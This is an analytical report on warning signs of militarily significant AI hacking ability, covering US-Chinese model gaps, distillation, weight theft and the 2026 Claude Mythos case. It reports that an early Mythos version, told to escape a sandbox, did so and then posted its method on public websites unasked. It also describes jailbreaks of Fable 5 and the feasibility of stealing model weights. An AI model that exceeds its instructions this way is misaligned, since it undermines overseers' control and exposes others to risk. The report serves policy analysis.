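| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| The Decoder, reporting CAISI's result | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
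| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 in hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains part of the spread in estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Private tests are the better guide because their questions are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

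Some estimates measure the gap in scores rather than time. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent in March. A small difference in scores can still amount to months of work if the leading models have similar scores, so this doesn't refute the estimates based on time.

The hacking figures are the relevant ones for an official worried about network intrusion. By these figures, when an American developer releases a model with a new hacking ability, a comparable Chinese open model should follow four to seven months later, so the American release can serve as a warning. The government in the earlier example, which needs seven months to respond, would be ready just in time if the gap were seven months and three months late if it were four. UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict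 whether open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. What matters militarily is when each country first had an ability, and a developer may have had it for months before release. The gap between the two countries' first possession of an ability is

$$\text{true gap} = \text{public gap} + A - C$$

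where *A* is how long the American developer had the ability before releasing it, and *C* is the same interval for the Chinese developer. Suppose the public gap is three months. If the American company waited three months and the Chinese company one, the true gap is five months. If the American company waited one month and the Chinese company six, China had the ability two months before the United States did.

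Americans can roughly estimate *A* because dates leak and companies sometimes publish them. They know much less about *C*. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than comparisons suggest. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the published scores earlier with private models.

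A model whose weights are withheld can also leave an estimate out of date. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. Alibaba said the model rivals those from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Alibaba is right, the open-weight gap now leaves out the best Chinese model. CAISI cannot put Qwen4-Max through the tests it ran on GLM-5.2. It could at most send questions to Alibaba's servers, where the company could log them, refuse them, or change the model from one day to the next.

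Alibaba has the same commercial reasons as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep its weights private, so its decision not to release Qwen4-Max's weights is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous. But the decision reduces what outsiders can find out, and if other Chinese developers do the same, the United States will lose its best source of information about Chinese AI.

### How Moonshot lowered a hacking score

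A developer can also release a model that is weaker in one respect than it could have been. Moonshot did this openly with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

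It then compared two versions on an internal test. Each version received the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control. The version trained on the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version on 81 percent.

Moonshot said it was trying to limit misuse and did not want a model that anyone can download to push hacking ability beyond what closed models already offered. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-driven attacks. Nothing suggests that the company was trying to mislead a foreign government, and it probably would not have published both scores if it were.

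Outsiders have been able to test the model Moonshot released since 4 November, but they have never had access to the version that scored higher. They know about the higher score only because Moonshot disclosed it. A developer that wanted to mislead outsiders could publish the weaker model, say nothing about the stronger one, and give the stronger one to its government.

The drop was too small to hide much in this case. The released model fails twice as often, on 19 percent of tasks instead of 9.5, but it is still far ahead of Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score as 33 percent. An analyst who saw only the released model's score of 81 percent would have reached much the same conclusion. Hacking ability seems to come partly from general programming skill, so a developer that wanted to hide more of it might have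 to release a model that is worse at programming, and would lose customers as a result. Testers could also look for hidden ability with the same brief retraining that helps to expose deliberate failure.

### Buildings, chips, contracts and travel

Outsiders who can't test a model may still be able to see the data centres used to build it. Satellites photograph Chinese data centres as easily as American ones, but the pictures are harder to interpret because a Chinese site may contain American chips, Chinese chips or very few of either. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system needed 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as the Nvidia system it competed with. An analyst who judges a Chinese site by its cooling equipment, using American sites as a guide, might therefore overestimate its computing power by a factor of more than two.

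A data centre might also stand idle. In 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of China's new computing capacity was unused, after local governments and investors had rushed to build it. Some training also takes place abroad, where photographs of China would not show it. The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia that year with 60 hard drives full of training data, to use Nvidia chips in a rented data centre.

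Smuggled chips are hard to count. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that they leave no formal records, and that states may keep chips in secret military data centres. Prosecutions occasionally reveal part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with an invented company's name. At around $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips. Outsiders can estimate the total only roughly. The Center for a New American Security put the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

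A smuggling case shows that someone in China wanted restricted chips badly enough to break the law, but not what they wanted them for, since a company with a popular chatbot needs the same chips as a weapons laboratory. A lack of legal purchases is ambiguous too. The Cipher Brief reported after the May 2026 summit in Beijing that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but that Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese suppliers. This may mean that China no longer needs American chips, or only that Beijing is willing to accept slower progress in order to build up its own industry.

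Observers can learn more about purpose from military procurement notices. Units of the People's Liberation Army publish many of their unclassified tenders, including the buyer and the equipment wanted. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) identifies 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen of that year's military tenders mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

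Such notices are good evidence that a military is trying to field a model, which usually happens well after the model has gained its abilities. They are a poor way to detect an unknown model, because the most sensitive purchases are secret. A tender for help connecting DeepSeek to a logistics system reveals nothing about the model that CAISI couldn't learn by downloading it. It would be more informative if a unit known for hacking asked for thousands of chips, or stopped publishing tenders after years of doing so.

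Travel limits resemble the silence that Flyorov noticed, but they have many possible causes. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The advice went to people across the industry, so it didn't point to any particular project. Barnett suggests recruitment as a clearer sign. Few people can advance the best models, so a government might find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret programme without being noticed.

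### Copying a stronger model, or stealing it

A rival can also catch up without buying many chips or hiring anyone remarkable. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only accounts with the stronger model's provider and some money.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported more than 16 million exchanges between those accounts and Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and outsiders can't check most of its evidence, but the accusation has had political effects. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes new threats the Trump administration made in July over intellectual property, and The Cipher Brief mentions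 a bill in Congress aimed at such copying.

A company whose model is being copied through distillation can sometimes detect it, though satellites can't. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax distilling Claude before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a newer Claude model came out, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. The copier's questions show what it wants its model to learn. If a foreign developer's disguised accounts suddenly sent a million questions about moving through defended computer networks, an American company could warn its government months before the resulting model appeared, but it would first have to work out who was behind the accounts.

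Copying a stronger model (distillation) helps a developer narrow the gap more than take the lead, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. A model that only vetted customers may use is also hard to copy, and copying may transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at writing exploits.

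Stealing the weights has none of these limits. The thief gets the whole model at once, including abilities the developer has not announced. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but one small cluster can run it. Because the thief needs no large data centre, long training run or new researchers, the theft would produce almost none of the signals discussed so far. Estimates of the gap would not change either, unless the thief released the model.

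A developer may not notice that its model has been stolen, because the thief takes a copy and the original is still there. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account in May 2022, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google did not find out until late 2023. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026. Ding took documents rather than model weights, and a terabyte of weights would be easier to spot in transit, but a state's hackers would probably be more careful than one employee.

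American officials therefore can't expect to learn of such a theft by watching China. They would do better to have their own experts try to steal a model from an American developer, to find out how hard it is. If the experts succeed, officials should assume that a rival could have any ability found in that developer's laboratory, whatever the gap between the two countries' public models.

### The bomber gap

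A rival may hide its strength, but it may also appear stronger than it is. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers saw what seemed to be 28 new long-range bombers of a type they called the Bison. By the usual account, ten of them flew past the stand, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more. American analysts used the count to judge how fast Soviet factories were working, and some expected as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

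The US Air Force wanted more bombers, which gave it a strong reason to believe the high figure. In 1956 Congress gave it about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. That summer American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union, and their photographs showed far fewer bombers than estimated. The Soviet Union eventually built only around a hundred Bison bombers.

The observers had seen real aircraft, but they worked out a production rate from a display that the other side controlled. A Chinese developer's launch announcement is also a display, though it is aimed at customers and investors rather than foreign generals. Z.ai and DeepSeek both chose comparisons that made their models look months more advanced than CAISI found them to be. An American company that wants government contracts or lighter regulation has the same reason to accept those comparisons as the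 Air Force had to accept the figure of 800.

CAISI could correct Z.ai's claim within weeks because it had the weights. It doesn't have the weights for Qwen4-Max, and there is no equivalent of the U-2 spy plane for inspecting a model on a server in Hangzhou. An analyst who has to estimate the model's strength can at least separate Alibaba's claims from outside measurements, and give a range wide enough to allow for Alibaba overstating or understating that strength.

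## Which signals gave warning before Claude Mythos in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the closest thing so far to a real test of the signals. Anthropic built it as a general model but kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking, and the US government briefly restricted its successors on national security grounds. Enough dates are now public to work out who could have known about it, and how early. But it is only one case, and experts still disagree about whether the model crossed a militarily significant threshold.

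### From first use to the end of the export controls

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| March | METR tests an early version |
| By 7 April | Details of a new, larger class of model leak, and Anthropic briefs US officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to selected organisations |
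| Spring | Axios reports that the National Security Agency is using the model |
| 8 May | METR publishes its time horizon estimate |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 11 June | Senator Mark Warner describes tests on classified systems |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
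| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the announcement, describes early signs during training that Claude Mythos would have very strong general abilities. Because of these signs, Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours checking how an early version behaved before letting employees use it widely. The check missed some problems. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

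On 7 April Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. MeriTalk reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft, other large companies and more than 40 further organisations joined, and that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic had also briefed senior American officials, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*.

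The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, soon had the model too, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The agency apparently wanted the model enough to use it even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. It is unclear how the NSA used the model, though other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. The quick adoption is some evidence that small, technically skilled organisations don't need decades to absorb a new AI tool.

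On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to vetted users. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Fable 5 passes questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company shut off both models for everyone.

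The government feared that people could "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning get round its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* cites a Fortune report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter after Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The dispute ended after 18 days. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its strongest models before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

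The stated reason for the directive was a weakness in the safeguards, not a new ability. A foreign analyst could easily have misread it as a response to some alarming discovery, because the United States had never before applied export controls directly to an AI model, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* notes. The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few bodies that could have told an ally how dangerous the models were. In August five Democratic senators complained that the government's standards for judging a model's risk were still opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

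### What the model did in tests

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits rather than finding flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, each model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the Firefox browser, and had to turn them into code that could read and copy a secret. Opus 4.6 could use only one of the underlying bugs, and not reliably, while Mythos Preview used four. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer, so a real attack would have needed more steps.

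The model also solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in each of ten attempts. By then the benchmark was too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, where the task is to reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description, the model scored 83 percent, up from 67 percent for Opus 4.6.

British tests showed a similar improvement. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the undefended 32-step range. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, while no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

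Outside testers found that in April the model could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. A newer version later completed AISI's own industrial range, so at least some of these limits were short-lived.

Another test measured how fast the model could exploit flaws after software makers had published fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix changed, and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos used 18 of 21 such flaws in the core of Windows to crash it and wrote eight distinct exploits. The first took 31 minutes and the slowest about 5.7 hours. A military that takes weeks to install updates would have to worry about such attacks even if the model never found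 a new flaw.

Mythos 5 was modestly better still. According to Epoch AI, it completed 36.7 percent of runs in the security company Irregular's test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview.

### How early each signal appeared

Counting back from 7 April gives the lead time of each signal:

| Signal | Lead time | Who could see it | What it pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute and investment | many months | anyone | larger models, but no particular ability |
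| AISI's first estimate of growth in hacking ability | 4 to 5 months | AISI | steady progress |
| AISI's revised estimate | 5 to 9 weeks | AISI | faster progress in hacking |
| METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 | 6½ weeks | anyone | continued progress in software |
| Internal use of Mythos | 6 weeks | Anthropic's staff | a jump |
| METR's test of an early version | 1 to 5 weeks | METR and Anthropic | a horizon of at least 16 hours |
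| Leaked details | probably weeks | anyone | a larger model |
| Briefings | unknown | selected officials | a jump in hacking |
| Hiring and secrecy | none | – | nothing specific |

The general trend in task length gave no warning of a jump. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the 12 hours reached in early February would become about 18 by 7 April. METR estimated that the early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the trend, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval fits both a model slightly worse than Opus 4.6 and one more than two doublings ahead of it, so the test could not have shown a jump clearly. METR also tested a weaker version than the one Glasswing members received, and the public saw the result a month after the announcement.

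Outsiders tried to estimate the model's time horizon from its benchmark scores. On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted about 16 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated around 40 hours, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87. An official who read all three could have concluded that the model was strong, but the estimates varied too widely to establish much about how strong it was.

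The AI Security Institute (AISI) had the most useful advance signal, because it measured hacking directly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the February figure was internal, so outsiders learned of it only in May. A British official who saw it in February would have known that hacking ability was growing almost twice as fast as previously thought. Mythos Preview then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, reaching the limit of what the tests could measure.

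Before the announcement, Anthropic had also disclosed that Opus 4.6 could find flaws in Firefox but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. An analyst who knew this could have decided to watch for better exploit writing as a possible next improvement. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One that observers had been waiting for such a model for some time. They expected the ability but did not necessarily know it would arrive in April.

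Anthropic's own staff had the strongest evidence six weeks before the announcement, but even they misjudged parts of it. In the first weeks, several people claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. A government that heard from an enthusiastic employee in early March would have been right to take the tip seriously and to ask for a test before believing the details.

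According to Forecasting AI Futures, leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new class called Capybara, larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus models. This suggested a better model overall, and members of the public who knew that hacking skill tends to rise with general programming skill could have guessed that it would also be better at hacking.

Compute gave the earliest warning, but data centres gave no sign that exploit writing would improve so much. Hiring gave no specific warning either. Anthropic advertised for a chemical weapons specialist in March, but that job had nothing to do with hacking. The company said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the model's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic may therefore have had no team of hacking instructors for an analyst to notice.

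Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind Claude Mythos and concluded that they had worked without significant help from AI. If that is right, an analyst who waited for AI to speed up its own development would probably have missed this jump in capability.

How much warning a government got therefore depended mostly on its relationship with Anthropic and the testers. The British government could have had five to nine weeks' notice that hacking ability was accelerating. American officials had notice from the time they were briefed. A rival government without spies inside the company had only the public trend and the leak until the announcement on 7 April.

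### Was the jump above the trend?

The answer depends on the measure. On AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it. Dividing the second slope by the first shows how much progress sped up:

| Model where the line bends | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
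| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

Forecasting AI Futures calculated these slopes and estimated that Mythos Preview brought six to nine months of ordinary progress in two months. The ratio of 4.3 depends almost entirely on the gap between two models' scores, so a small error in either would change it a lot. Anthropic also admits that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's capabilities precisely.

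Todd notes that outsiders who converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale found the model roughly on trend. That scale includes other companies' models, and Anthropic had been behind, so the same result could be a jump for Anthropic but fairly ordinary for the industry.

The jump was clearer in exploit writing. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and put the April version of Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics who thought the two models were equal had been looking at results for the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview.

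The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Across 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing paid for a huge search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

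Mythos Preview's larger size probably explains a good part of its jump above the earlier trend. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Nine days after announcing it, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which returned to the old trend. This fits the size explanation, since the leak had placed Mythos above the Opus class. Anthropic instead credits research by its staff but keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much size and research each contributed.

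Whether an ability came from a clever idea or a bigger training run makes no difference to a military, but it matters for predicting the next jump. If the cause was a single increase in size, that would suggest a return to the old pace of progress. This was a reasonable guess in April, but METR's later study of Anthropic makes it less convincing, since it found that the company's models were still improving at about twice the old pace in October.

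### "Almost all of our classified systems"

The most dramatic claim about Mythos reached the public third-hand. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, privately told Senator Mark Warner about tests of the model on government networks. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Warner said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to Rudd. Virtual Uncle, a small website, gives a longer version of Warner's remarks, in which he warns against relying on voluntary testing because another company's chief executive might be less ethical. Warner was arguing for regulation, so he had good reason to use the most striking example available.

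The Economist then quoted the sentence in an article about the export controls. On the weekend of 20 and 21 June, social media users claimed it showed that the NSA had confirmed a breach, as if Mythos had attacked the agency from outside. Some news coverage added to the confusion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* referred to an "alleged breach", although the outlet also published an article correcting the story.

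Shashank Joshi, the defence editor who had written the Economist article, responded on 21 June. Joshi had quoted Warner accurately, but wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally", since the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats. The word "surely" suggests that Joshi was making an informed guess and had not seen a record of the test.

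SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carries an Associated Press story in which an unnamed US official gave a narrower account than Warner's. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

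The official did not deny that Mythos eventually broke in, so both accounts can be partly true. Warner may have repeated Rudd's words exactly, Rudd may have used "broke into" loosely, or the official may have played down an embarrassing result. The public evidence supports the claim that the model quickly found flaws in highly sensitive systems during an authorised test, but not that it took control of almost all of them within hours.

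Warner spoke one day before the export-control directive, but no public evidence shows that the tests on classified systems caused it. Anthropic and the administration both described a dispute about jailbreaks instead.

### Did Mythos cross a military threshold?

The case that Claude Mythos, a general model, became militarily significant starts with exploit writing. By April it could turn software flaws into working attacks far more often than its predecessors, and by June Anthropic had shown that it could do so within hours of reading a fix. It had also taken over a whole simulated network, and an intelligence agency was using it despite a political dispute with Anthropic. If Rudd's remark was even roughly accurate, a state with this model could threaten networks that a rival believed were safe.

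Others see a strong tool that depends on skilled people. In a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted access restored, so they had a reason to play down the danger. The test results partly support their view, because the simulated network had no defenders and Mythos Preview could not escape from a well-configured sandbox.

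The need for experts is a weak objection because a military hacking unit consists of experts. How much the model adds to what they could already do matters more. Mythos could also have crossed a threshold while being "not uniquely good", because several models could have crossed it at about the same time.

Mythos probably did make a material difference to what states have to defend against, at least on networks that are slow to install updates. Nobody has shown publicly that it could start outside a professionally guarded military network and take control of something important inside, which is the stricter threshold for network intrusion. The records of the NSA tests could settle much of the argument:

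| Question about the tests | Answer that would suggest a crossing | Answer that would suggest a strong tool |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the model start? | outside the network, without passwords | inside, with an account or the source code |
| What did it do with the flaws? | used them to take control | listed them for people to check |
| How much did people help? | they gave it a goal and left it alone | they chose targets and repaired failed attacks |
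| Was anyone defending? | a live team tried to stop it and failed | nobody responded to alarms |
| How long would the same experts need without it? | weeks or months | hours or days |

Answering the last question requires a comparison that the tests may not have included. The government could have equally skilled teams attack similar networks with live defenders, some using Mythos, some Opus 4.6 and some no AI. If the teams without AI took 30 days to gain control, those with Opus 4.6 took 25 and those with Mythos took two, then Mythos would have made most of the difference, and 7 April would be roughly the right date to count back from. If the teams with Opus 4.6 took only four days, most of the change would have come with that earlier model, in February, and several of the signals that seemed to give weeks of warning would have come too late.

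## Do several weak signals add up to a reliable warning?

In the weeks before Claude Mythos, outsiders had several weak signs that a stronger model might be coming, such as its predecessor's 12-hour time horizon and leaked details of a larger class of model. None was strong enough to act on alone. Weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't all repeat the same piece of evidence.

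### Multiplying the odds

To combine signals, an analyst turns the starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each signal, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times LR_3$$

In a hypothetical example, an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that some model will be able to break into defended military networks within a year. A government tester then reports a jump in performance on its hacking range, which is three times as likely if such a model is coming within a year as if it is not. A training contractor advertises for hundreds of people who have broken into guarded networks, and a developer omits hacking results from a report that has always included them. Each of these is twice as likely if such a model is coming within a year. Multiplying 1/9 by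 3, 2 and 2 gives odds of 12 to 9, or about a 57 percent chance.

This is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that, whether or not the threshold is near, seeing one signal doesn't make the others more likely. Suppose the three signals were instead a higher score on a coding benchmark, a longer time horizon and a higher rank on a general capability index, with the same ratios of 3, 2 and 2. One new model that is good at programming would produce all three. The first signal would raise the probability from 10 percent to 25 percent, but the other two would hardly change it, because they were already expected once the first appeared.

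Many real cases lie in between. The analyst then has to work out the second ratio given that the first signal has already appeared. If the time horizon would now lengthen in 90 percent of cases when the threshold is near and in 75 percent when it isn't, its ratio is 1.2 instead of 2. With a ratio of 1.1 for the index, the probability that the threshold is near is about 31 percent.

A shared cause does no harm if the cause is the dangerous ability itself. Two hacking tests that both improve because a model has become better at breaking into networks are both right. The trouble comes from causes that can produce the signals without the ability:

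| Signals that tend to appear together | Cause that could mislead | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, capability indexes, time horizons | training on short coding tasks that a program can check | an attack on an unfamiliar network with live defenders |
| Chip orders, data centres, spending commitments | expected sales to ordinary customers | records of what the chips are used for |
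| Expert surveys, prediction markets, published forecasts | forecasters reading the same charts and one another | a test of the ability in question |
| Announcements of danger, restricted releases | a company's wish to look powerful | results that outsiders can reproduce |

Some signals are calculated from others. Outsiders derived their early estimates of Mythos's time horizon from its benchmark scores, so an analyst who counted both would have counted the scores twice. Analysts can avoid this by drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, with a probability for each link. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes such networks for judging how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. The analyst still has to estimate the probabilities, but colleagues can then debate one link at a time.

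### Signals that fail to appear

An analyst who watches a long list of signals will nearly always see some of them. Suppose there are 20 independent signals, each with a 10 percent chance of appearing in a month when nothing is happening. Three or more will appear in about a third of such months, so the analyst also has to count the signals that did not appear.

If a signal appears 60 percent of the time when the threshold is near and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, its likelihood ratio is 3. Its absence has a ratio of one half, which is 40 percent divided by 80 percent. In the first example, the absence of a fourth such signal would lower the probability from 57 percent to 40 percent.

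Sometimes the absence of a signal is itself a warning. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied this kind of reasoning to the weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was quite informative, but the Americans misread it. The probability of any particular attack was still fairly low, but the possible losses were so great that even a low probability could have been worth reporting to the people in charge.

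### RAND's ratings of the evidence

The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues rates six kinds of evidence that people use to forecast AGI:

| Evidence | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | high | necessary for ability, but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | high | markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | high | definitions vary and participants may be biased |
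| Scaling laws (regular gains from more compute and data) | medium | new methods could break the pattern |
| Forecasts of a specific date | low | no track record |
| Forecasts of economic impact | low | nobody knows how fast adoption will be |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date, so a high rating does not imply a high likelihood ratio. Compute gets the top rating, but companies would be building data centres on much the same scale even if no military threshold were near.

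The top rating for shifting forecasts is also open to doubt. The study treats surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, and counts their agreement as strengthening the signal. But according to the same study, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If so, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The study is a review of existing work, and its ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Language models drafted most of the text, which the human authors directed and checked.

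A second table lists five things to monitor: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, AI's share of AI research, measurable economic gains, the cost of training runs (and whether spending more still helps), and performance in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Only the last directly concerns military thresholds. In early 2026 the study described models as having broad knowledge in these sensitive areas but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. By April, Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network. This supports the study's view that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast.

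Sarma and colleagues also suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should reassess if either of two triggers occurs. The first is AI completing software projects of several weeks alone, and the second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. It is already hard to say whether the first has occurred, because the web browser and C compiler that agents wrote early in 2026 were projects of that length, but both were imperfect. OpenAI's figure of 46 percent for October is a success rate on tasks of two to four hours, not a share of all research, so it doesn't show that the second trigger is close.

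### Should a trigger be automatic?

The study recommends only reassessment and cautions against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. According to the study, this is because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

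The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Policy may have stayed the same because nobody had promised to change it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists conditions for pausing AI development that someone might have set in 2020, such as AI behaving deceptively. Models have since met or nearly met all of them, and development has continued. Because the author wrote the list in hindsight, it doesn't show what anyone would have agreed to in 2020, but it does show how easily people get used to things that would once have alarmed them.

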